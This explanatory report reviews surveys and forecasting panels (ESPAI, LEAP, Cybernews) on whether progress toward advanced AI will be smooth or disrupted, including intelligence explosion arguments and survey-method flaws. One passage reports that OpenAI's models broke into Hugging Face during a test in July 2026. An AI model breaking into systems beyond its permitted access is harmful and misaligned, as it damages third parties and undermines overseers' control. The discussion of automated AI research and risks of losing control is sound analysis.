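# Will the path to advanced AI be smooth or disrupted? What researchers and forecasters expect, and how their views have changed

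## What would a smooth or a disrupted path to advanced AI look like?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly for more than a decade. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the range and skill of a capable human, has become "a concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers. Definitions of AGI differ, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level.

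Most public argument is about when advanced AI will arrive. The course of progress before and after that date also matters, because it affects how much warning people get and how long they have to adapt. The path is smooth if progress follows its earlier trend closely enough that extending the trend would have predicted it, and disrupted if progress departs from the trend, upward or downward.

### Why a steady exponential counts as smooth

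Suppose the longest task that the best AI system can finish, measured in hours of human work, doubles every year. It starts at 1 hour and goes to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Because the rule stays the same, someone who knew the first three values and kept doubling would have got the other three right. But the first step adds one hour and the last adds sixteen, so anyone who watches the absolute gains will think that progress is speeding out of control. The table compares this invented series with two others that start in the same way.

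| Year | Steady doubling (hours) | Acceleration (hours) | Stall or halt (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 128 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 2,048 | 5 |

In the acceleration column, the yearly multiple rises from 2 to 4, 8 and 16. At year 2, nobody could tell from the numbers alone which column they were in. Genewein and colleagues describe the general case, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing, rather than staying constant as it does in exponential growth. On paper, a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date, the mathematical "singularity". They add that in real systems, frictions usually bring the rate down long before that, and the curve bends into an S.

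Whether progress looks smooth or disrupted also depends on what is measured. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms, then round the product of 11.25 down. At that rate, ability would rise linearly if each further gain took ten times the compute of the one before, but exponentially if ability grew in proportion to compute. Scoring rules can also make gradual progress look sudden. Sarma and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which apparently sudden new abilities of language models showed gradual improvement once the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scores with finer ones.

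Two measures recur in the debate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The research organisation Epoch AI produces it to compare old and new models on one scale, since any single benchmark soon becomes too easy to tell the best models apart.

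### Acceleration, stall and halt

People use "disruption" for very different kinds of break from a trend. The upward kind is a sudden acceleration. Its extreme form is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster, pushing capability far above the earlier trend. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe it as advances that would otherwise take years arriving within months or less. They regard that as a qualitative shift from the "rapid but largely steady progress" of recent years.

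The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked as a cryptologist with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop that condition. Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but many people have since doubted this, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes. Good's premises don't guarantee an explosion, because if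 each improvement is half the size of the one before, the improvements can continue for ever while their total stays below a fixed limit.

Later authors set the threshold in different places. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asks about a loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) includes the wording from the 2023 round. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, gave their interviewees a definition that ends in "exponential growth". Taken literally, exponential growth could fit the smooth column of the table, although under the same definition each round of improvement comes faster than the last.

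AI research can also use AI heavily without speeding up. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour in November 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). That figure measures the effort going into research, and Sarma and colleagues point out that more automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace.

Progress can stall if current methods stop yielding gains, chips or training data run short, or lenders and investors withdraw. AI research has stalled before, in periods known as AI winters. Sarma and colleagues think another is plausible, and they list a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks and tighter credit among the possible causes.

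They also list public backlash and regulation, but those belong to a separate case, a halt, in which governments, companies or outside events stop work that could technically have continued. A law might forbid large training runs, rival companies might agree to pause, or a war might cut off the supply of chips. The table puts stalls and halts in one column because progress looks flat in both. A stall lasts until someone finds a better method or more money, whereas a halt by decision can end as soon as the decision is reversed or expires. After that, progress might be faster than before if hardware has become cheaper in the meantime.

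Writers on AI policy use the term "warning shot" for a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that might provoke a strong public or government response of this kind. A possible example is the incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. By mid-September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that he was open to slowing the company's development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for a slowdown, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Being open to a slowdown is far short of halting development, but the pressure came from an event and from company heads, not from any technical limit.

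### Speed and shape

Suppose two forecasters both expect human-level AI in 2035. One expects each year's systems to be somewhat better than the last, with offices and laboratories adopting them as they arrive. The other expects modest gains until 2034 and then a leap. Despite agreeing on the date, they disagree on nearly everything a government would want to know about the years before it. Forecasters can also expect very different dates, such as 2030 and 2060, and both expect gradual progress. Sarma and colleagues observe that even *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario from 2025 with very early dates, may be consistent with gradual change after AGI arrives.

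Takeoff is the usual term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Sarma and colleagues compare two ways of defining its speed. For the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead uses economic growth, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

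Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be very fast, because output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has grown at any time on record. The takeoff would be continuous and people would see it coming, but it would still be a disrupted path, since no extension of past growth would have predicted it. A forecaster can therefore expect gradual change without expecting a smooth path.

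### Capability and social effect

AI can also improve fast while its use spreads slowly. Sarma and colleagues divide the process into three stages. First, a system with a given capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Next, firms and the public adopt it in everyday products and work. Finally, it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. So a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

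History supports long gaps. Productivity across American manufacturing did not rise until two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, but opening an account is much weaker evidence of adoption than reorganising a factory. Very capable systems might also shorten the gap by helping with their own adoption, which is why Sarma and colleagues hesitate to apply the precedent of electricity to AI.

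If AI capabilities advance quickly but deployment lags, the path could look smooth to the public but disrupted to people inside the labs. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by three-quarters each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. On those assumptions, society would still face years of upheaval from existing AI even if frontier capability stopped improving entirely.

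### Whose forecasts?

Claims about the path rest largely on opinion, and researchers collect it in several ways that reach different people.

Surveys of published researchers go to everyone who has recently had a paper at a leading conference or in a leading journal. ESPAI is the main example. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the first round, in 2016, drew answers from 352 of 1,634 authors at two machine-learning conferences. The December 2024 round covered six venues, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses to 19,874 invitations. It published the results only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The sample probably includes too few staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at those venues.

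Survey results can depend as much on who answers as on what is asked. An earlier and widely cited survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom had 170 respondents. Only 29 were leading AI experts, and 72 came from a conference devoted to AGI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that the AGI group was also the most eager to take part.

Forecasting panels repeatedly ask the same pool of people precise questions, some of which can be resolved soon enough for the organisers to score the answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, which surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts as well as the general public. LEAP also includes superforecasters, who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments and usually know less about AI than the experts but more about prediction.

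Open platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold let anyone enter a forecast and update it at any time. Their forecasts change within days of news, and Metaculus has a good record on questions that have already been resolved. But the platforms need questions that can be resolved, so they replace "AGI" with a list of concrete tests. Sarma and colleagues suspect that these narrower targets make the platforms' dates earlier than those of the surveys.

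Named individuals, mostly company heads and well-known critics, explain their reasoning, which a survey rarely captures, and some of them know about unreleased systems. But they also have fame, money or a reputation at stake. Interview studies fall between a survey and a set of individual views. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies were.

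### Reading the questions and the numbers

ESPAI asks about the end point in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines can do every task without human help, and do it better and at lower cost than people. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. For both, ESPAI tells respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the definitions cover capability rather than social effect.

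Respondents in the December 2024 round put HLMI at 2042 and FAOL at 2098, although the two sound almost equivalent. The term "HLMI" also has more than one definition. Müller and Bostrom had used it for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar than the ESPAI definition. Sarma and colleagues in places use Müller and Bostrom's wording to describe the ESPAI results.

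A median forecast is the middle one, with half of the answers below it and half above. If three people say 2030, 2040 and 2100, the median is 2040, while the average is about 2057 because the one late answer raises it. ESPAI calculates its headline dates differently. Grace and colleagues explain that each respondent links three years to three probabilities, and the researchers fit a curve through those points and then average the curves of all respondents. The published date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. It may be a year that no respondent named, and it is a poor guide to when respondents think HLMI will happen, since the 2023 round that gave 50% by 2047 also gave 10% by 2027.

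The way the question is asked also affects the result. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Medians can mislead when forecasters disagree about the shape of progress. If some expect an explosion and others a plateau, the median may look like steady progress, which hardly any of them expects. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that where growth may be exponential or hyperbolic, the range of outcomes widens so fast that a median may be of little use to a decision-maker.

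Many forecasts are also conditional, meaning they apply only if a stated condition is met. ESPAI respondents are told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when they answer the HLMI questions. A respondent who fears a world war in the 2030s must leave that risk out of her answer. Suppose she gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on that assumption, but also sees a 20% chance of a disruption that would rule it out by then. Her unconditional probability is 0.8 times 0.5, or 40%. The condition excludes some kinds of halt from the forecast, but not a technical stall in which scientists keep working without making progress. It is unclear from the wording whether the condition also excludes a government ban on large AI projects that leaves the rest of science untouched.

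The FAOL questions did not include the condition, so part of the gap between the two dates could reflect respondents who expect serious disruption. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility alongside several others and do not choose among them. The survey's questions about an intelligence explosion assume that HLMI already exists, so a researcher can call an explosion likely and still think it is a century away.

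## Do AI researchers expect a sudden acceleration?

Most AI researchers surveyed doubt that progress would accelerate greatly within two years of human-level AI, but they think a large acceleration is likely within thirty years of it. Their answers hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, even though the date by which they expected human-level AI moved 14 years earlier.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

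In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked several groups of researchers to assume that machines could already do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The researchers then estimated how likely it was that machines would go on to greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimates were 10% within two years of reaching the typical person's level and 75% within thirty years.

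The 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI researchers were more cautious, with medians of 5% and 50%. They are probably a better guide to the field than the whole sample, which included a large group from the AGI conference. But both groups thought a jump within two years was unlikely, and they disagreed mostly about the longer period.

The thirty-year figure is weak evidence that researchers expect a sudden acceleration, because steady improvement may be enough to take machines from the level of a typical worker to well beyond the best one in that time. Steady improvement probably couldn't do that in two years, so the two-year figure is a better measure of how many researchers expect a break from the trend.

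### The explosion argument

AI Impacts kept the two-year and thirty-year periods in ESPAI and added a question about the argument for an intelligence explosion. To keep the survey short, it gives each respondent only one of three questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists 299 answers to the question about the argument, 298 to one about faster technological progress and 282 to one about machines far better than humans. In total, less than a third of the 2,778 participants answered one of these questions.

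The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this loop could bring the tenfold speed-up in less than five years. Respondents choose one of five probability ranges for the argument being "broadly correct".

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
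| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was "about even", but researchers disagreed widely. Only 24% chose that range in 2023, and almost as many chose the lowest one. In both 2016 and 2023, 29% thought the argument more likely right than wrong. The share who thought it more likely wrong fell from 50% to 47%, but with about 300 answers that difference could easily be chance.

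Accepting the argument also doesn't mean predicting an explosion. The argument is conditional, so a researcher can accept it while doubting that AI will ever do nearly all research, and its conclusion is only that the loop *could* speed up progress tenfold. On the other hand, someone who expects a huge acceleration over fifteen years might reject the argument because its time limit is less than five years. Answers to the other two questions are easier to interpret because they are probabilities of an event.

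### After HLMI

In both questions, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point. One group estimates the chance that global technological improvement will then "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" because of machine intelligence. Another estimates the chance that there will be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". Grace and colleagues report the medians for 2022 and 2023 and compare them with the 2016 medians.

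| Median probability | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic technological speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatic technological speed-up within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Machines vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Machines vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

A tenfold speed-up in two years would be very abrupt. The rate of progress would have to multiply by about 3.2 each year, whereas it would have to grow by only about 8% a year to increase tenfold over thirty years. Either would be an upward disruption if the earlier trend gave no reason to expect it, but the slower one would give people decades to notice and adapt.

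The thirty-year answers don't show whether respondents expected a gradual rise or a sudden jump. Someone who expects a gradual rise over three decades and someone who expects nothing for fifteen years and then a sudden jump could both answer 80%. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers doubt an immediate jump, but much weaker evidence that they expect a gradual rise.

Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant "did not overall expect an intelligence explosion" but gave the possibility substantial credence. This is a fair reading of the two-year answers but fits the thirty-year answers less well, since giving an 80% chance to technology advancing ten times as fast means expecting drastic change, whether or not it counts as an explosion.

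The answers about a speed-up assume that HLMI has arrived, so estimating the chance of a speed-up by a particular date also requires a forecast for HLMI. The 2023 round put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 50%. Multiplying that by the 20% chance of a speed-up within two years of HLMI gives roughly a 10% chance of both by 2049. The true figure for the group could be higher, because people who expect HLMI early may also expect faster progress after it. AI Impacts asked only part of the sample the two-year question, and the HLMI forecast is itself conditional.

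The median answer of 10% for vastly better machines is surprisingly low. By definition, HLMI already does every task better and more cheaply than people, and the question counts a machine that is "vastly cheaper" as vastly better. If the computing cost of a fixed task fell by three-quarters a year, the rate in Genewein and colleagues' example, a machine that had only just undercut a human worker would cost one-sixteenth as much to run after two years. "All professions" includes physical work, and robots wouldn't become cheaper that quickly, but the low median still suggests that many respondents ignored cost and thought mainly about ability.

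Both questions also cover only the period after HLMI, which may be too late to catch the beginning of an acceleration, because AI could take over AI research before it can do every other job. In 2023, respondents gave an even chance of AI researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, and of HLMI within 24. The questions give a researcher who expects the explosion to happen in that gap no way to report it. She might even look like a sceptic, giving a low probability of a further tenfold speed-up after HLMI because she thinks most of the acceleration will already be over.

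### What researchers think drives progress

Another part of the 2023 survey gives a possible reason to doubt a rapid loop. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how AI progress would have changed over the previous decade with only half as much of one of five inputs: researcher effort, falling computing costs, work on training data, funding or progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress the least.

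Automated AI researchers would most directly increase those last two inputs. If computing power is the main constraint, a company with a million automated researchers might still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. On this view, AI research could be almost fully automated without progress becoming ten times faster.

But the answers don't settle the matter. Respondents thought every input had contributed substantially, and an unexpectedly large number answered 0% or 100%, which made Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question. Losing half of the human researchers is also very different from adding a vast number of artificial ones. And falling computing costs depend on chip research, which AI might speed up too.

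### Opinions on shape and dates

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median answers to the questions about an intelligence explosion did not change. The only one of those medians that differed from 2016 was the probability that machines would be vastly better than humans within thirty years of HLMI, which had risen from 50% to 60%.

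The questions are about what would happen *after* AI reaches a certain level, so evidence that AI will reach that level sooner needn't change the answers. Researchers may have concluded from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 that machines would soon do more of their work, without learning much about how quickly such machines could improve one another.

But the measure is also insensitive to small changes in opinion. Survey respondents tend to choose round numbers, and if many answer 10%, 20% or 80%, the median can stay the same while opinions change. The argument question also groups answers into five ranges, so a respondent who moves from 42% to 59% stays in the same range. The full distribution of answers to that question is therefore more informative than the median, and it also changed little between 2016 and 2023.

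Researchers' impressions of the recent past were also fairly stable. Grace and colleagues asked respondents whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. In 2016, 67% chose the second half and 10% the first. The shares were 56% and 18% in 2022, and 60% and 17% in 2023. A majority in every round felt that progress was accelerating, but this view was no more common after ChatGPT's release than in 2016.

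These impressions are a limited guide to the trend. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years, so a typical respondent was comparing two periods of about two and a half years. Steady doubling also feels like acceleration, so respondents who reported faster progress may have been describing a smooth path.

Opinions on a sudden acceleration can be compared only up to 2023. Portfolio reports the December 2024 round's results on dates, risks and the preferred pace of development, but not on the intelligence explosion questions. The forecast date for HLMI moved another five years closer in that round, and it isn't safe to assume that opinions on a sudden acceleration stayed the same again.

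### Who answers ESPAI

AI Impacts finds its respondents through their publications. For the 2023 round, it listed people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues and found email addresses for 92% of them, or 20,066 people. About 1,600 of the addresses didn't work. Of the other 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

The response rate has fallen with each round, from just over a fifth in 2016 to 17% in 2022. In the 2024 round it was about 10%, or 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 in its analysis. Its notice of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls the round the largest survey of AI researchers "conducted at the time", but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

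Low response rates are common in large email surveys. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, in which rates tended to be lower when more people were invited. For a list of more than 20,000 people, that analysis would predict a rate of about 10%. But a sample with a normal response rate can still be biased if the people who reply think differently from those who don't.

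A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results, suspected that many AI researchers weren't very worried about AI's risks, were less likely to open the survey, and would have answered differently. Sarma and colleagues mention that surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Both worried and optimistic researchers could believe that AI will become very powerful, so both biases could make the answers to the explosion questions overstate how much acceleration researchers expect.

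Nonresponse could have a large effect on the results. In 2023, 29% of respondents thought the intelligence explosion argument was more likely right than wrong. With a response rate of 15%, if only 10% of the people who didn't reply would have agreed, the share among everyone contacted would be about 13%.

To avoid such a gap, AI Impacts offered payment, which gives people with no special interest in the future of AI a reason to take part. In the 2023 pilot, it offered payment to one random group of 1,003 people and none to another group of the same size. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50. It also kept the invitation vague about the survey's contents, so that recipients would have little basis for judging whether the subject interested them.

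Grace and colleagues then looked for signs of bias in the replies. Most demographic groups had responded at similar rates. More than 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it, so few respondents skipped the stranger ones. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, and 10.3% about its social effects. These low figures make it unlikely that the sample was full of people who treat advanced AI as a cause.

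According to AI Impacts, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Of those who did respond, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction, compared with 58% of all respondents and 48% of those with at least twenty years in their current field. The similarity between highly cited researchers and all respondents suggests that the lower response rate had little effect on the extinction results, though opinions about speed could follow a different pattern.

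The checks make a severe bias less likely but can't rule it out, because they compare groups by traits such as seniority, and nobody knows what the people who didn't respond think. The change of venues is less worrying, because the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at either of the two conferences AI Impacts used in 2022 held very similar views to the full sample.

The sample probably has too few staff from the leading AI companies, which is its most important gap for questions about acceleration. These researchers see unreleased systems and know how much of their own work AI already does. They may also have joined because they believed in rapid progress, and many would gain financially from it.

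### Academics and company researchers

Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion was possible and when it might come.

A researcher can think an explosion is improbable and still call automated AI research one of the most urgent risks, because even a 10% chance of losing control of a technology within a few years would be urgent by most standards. The figure of 20 out of 25 therefore shows how seriously the interviewees took the possibility, and it isn't comparable to the 29% in ESPAI as a measure of belief in an explosion.

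The academics interviewed were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company staff were. If this difference holds generally, ESPAI makes the profession look more sceptical than it is, because too few of its respondents work at companies. This would offset some of the bias that critics of low response rates suspect, though nobody can say how much. The interviews can't provide an estimate, because Field and colleagues chose whom to invite and most of those invited didn't take part.

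The interviewees were also considering a definition based on growth in AI's own capabilities, whereas ESPAI asks about technology in general. A researcher could, for example, expect AI to become much better at programming and mathematics while drug trials and factory construction take as long as they do now.

The idea has at least become a normal research topic. ICML, one of the two conferences whose authors AI Impacts has surveyed in every round, planned a 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement. Field and colleagues mention the workshop, but they also note that many researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion and that AI research has a reputation for falling short of its biggest promises.

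### The Cybernews survey

The online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and 26.2% thought self-improving AI was already here, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report. Another 21.4% expected it within two years and 35% in three to 25 years, while 2.9% thought it would never happen.

The definition explains much of the result. Cybernews described recursive self-improvement as a system contributing to a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. A respondent who focused on the word "contributing" could reasonably say yes, because AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments. The description includes no minimum speed, so a respondent could also say yes while expecting steady progress.

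Other answers in the same survey point away from a sudden jump. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% of respondents (about 23 people) said it already existed. Only 5.9% (about six people) said the same of superintelligence, which would far surpass the best human experts in many fields. So most of those who believe that AGI has arrived don't believe that superintelligence has.

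Just over half (52.4%) thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% considered current methods sufficient and 26.2% thought they might be. If a breakthrough is needed, a smooth path is less likely, because progress could stall until someone finds one and then jump. ESPAI's questions about an intelligence explosion don't cover that kind of disruption, because they concern only the period after human-level AI exists.

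The Cybernews numbers deserve less weight than those from ESPAI. Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 respondents at random, the margin of error on the 26.2% would be about eight or nine percentage points either way. Its entry requirement was also looser, since anyone who had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning could qualify, including through preprints, which don't need to pass peer review. The survey also took place within weeks of Amodei's public call for a slowdown, when the dangers of advanced AI were unusually prominent in the news.

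## What do forecasting panels expect?

Forecasting panels expect large advances in AI by 2030, but most of their members don't expect AI to outdo people at most kinds of work by then. In a small pilot, AI experts asked directly about a sudden acceleration gave it a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. Economists told to assume that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2030 predict economic growth only about one percentage point higher than they otherwise would.

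### LEAP's panel and scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. At launch, it had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier studies, and the Institute weights the group's answers to match the national population.

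LEAP only partly makes up for ESPAI's shortage of staff from the leading AI companies. Twenty of LEAP's industry experts, about 6% of all its experts, worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Policy specialists made up 35%.

The first wave of questions described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. They cover what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A capability counts if an AI system can do the job about as reliably as a professional did in 2025, at a computing cost no higher than that professional's pay for the same time. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the same three-way division in a survey of economists and others, and the table draws on its summary.

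| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| General role | Capable assistant | Effective collaborator | Better than people at most mental and physical tasks |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research done in months or even days |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person a day | Almost all of those that take a person five days | Better than any freelance engineer |
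| Robots | Unload a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the dishes as fast as a person | Help in any home or factory |

Even in the slow scenario, AI can resolve most customer complaints, plan and book a family holiday, and make a three-minute song that listeners judge to be as good as one from a major label, but no car can drive itself everywhere. In the moderate scenario, robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI can write books good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate their publishing contracts.

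The scenarios describe a level of ability at one date, so a panellist can expect the rapid one without expecting a disrupted path. The lowest option is "slow", even for a panellist who expects progress to stall in 2027.

According to the Institute's first report, the average expert gave 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. The Institute made an error when it first described these percentages, so they need careful reading.

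Across the first three waves, the Institute found no consistent differences between its groups of experts. Of its 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. In Field and colleagues' interviews, by contrast, academics disagreed with company researchers. Both findings could be right, since few of LEAP's industry experts work at the leading companies and most of its early questions concern ordinary progress rather than an explosion.

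Superforecasters usually agreed with the experts, but where the two groups differed, the superforecasters mostly predicted less progress. The public predicted less than the experts in 71% of cases. Individuals within a group disagreed with each other far more than the groups did. For example, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave 30% or less.

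### What the 23% measures

When the Institute launched LEAP, it wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. But the questionnaire had asked experts to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the state of AI, not how likely each scenario was.

Two panellists can both give 23% as the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid", while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. Suppose one thinks there is a 23% chance that AI will reach the rapid level, and expects the whole panel to choose "rapid" if it does and nobody to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she expects is therefore 23%. The other is certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway.

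Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared the mistake to confusing a candidate's predicted share of the vote with her chance of winning. A candidate who is predicted to get 55% of the vote may have a far higher than 55% chance of winning. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), then worked through the consequences of the mistake and persuaded the Institute to change its wording.

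In one of titotal's examples, a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel's verdict would be "rapid" with 90% probability if progress were rapid, and with 20% probability if it were not. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, well above the 23% she gives rapid progress itself.

The same arithmetic applies to shares of the panel. If she expects 90% of members to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% to choose it otherwise, the average share she expects is again 36%. Someone who expects the same two shares but answers 23% must give rapid progress only about a 4% chance, since 0.04 × 90 + 0.96 × 20 is roughly 23. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The Institute penalises the square of the error, so her best answer is the average, 36%. If it penalised the size of the error without squaring it, she would do better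 to answer 20%, the share she thinks most likely.

Probably few panellists did any of this. The question was three and a half pages long, including its scenario descriptions, and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. One superforecaster, David Mathers, later said he had misread it. The report itself described the question in two different ways, neither of which matched the questionnaire. The 23% is therefore probably a mixture of expected shares and personal probabilities, in unknown proportions.

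By early December 2025, the Institute had corrected the report. It now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The Institute made the same change to its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, though a copy of the launch text with the old wording is still online.

The Institute's researchers defended the design of the question, but not the way they had reported it. They argued that people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that a vote by the panel gives the Institute something to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that asking people to predict the panel's vote can separate their own bias from the opinion of the group. For example, a panellist who will call any outcome rapid can still accurately forecast how the others will vote.

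The scoring argument justifies asking about the panel, but not asking only about the panel. titotal suggests asking forecasters for both their beliefs about AI and their beliefs about the other panellists, because one number can't separate the two. Someone who sees an even chance of rapid progress and trusts the panel to judge it correctly gives the same answer as someone who thinks the panel will choose at random. Karger also objected that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings. That is fair, since the error concerned one of 18 questions, but that question was among the few about AI progress as a whole, and the Institute had featured it in its announcement.

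A later survey by Karger and colleagues, run between October 2025 and February 2026, provides a rough check. Respondents estimated the probability of each scenario, with the outcome eventually to be judged by a panel of experts. The average probability for the rapid scenario was 14.0% among economists, 16.1% among other AI experts, 12.6% among superforecasters and 18.1% among the public. The LEAP panel took an abridged version of the survey in February 2026, and its median expert gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, twice the median among experts in the main survey.

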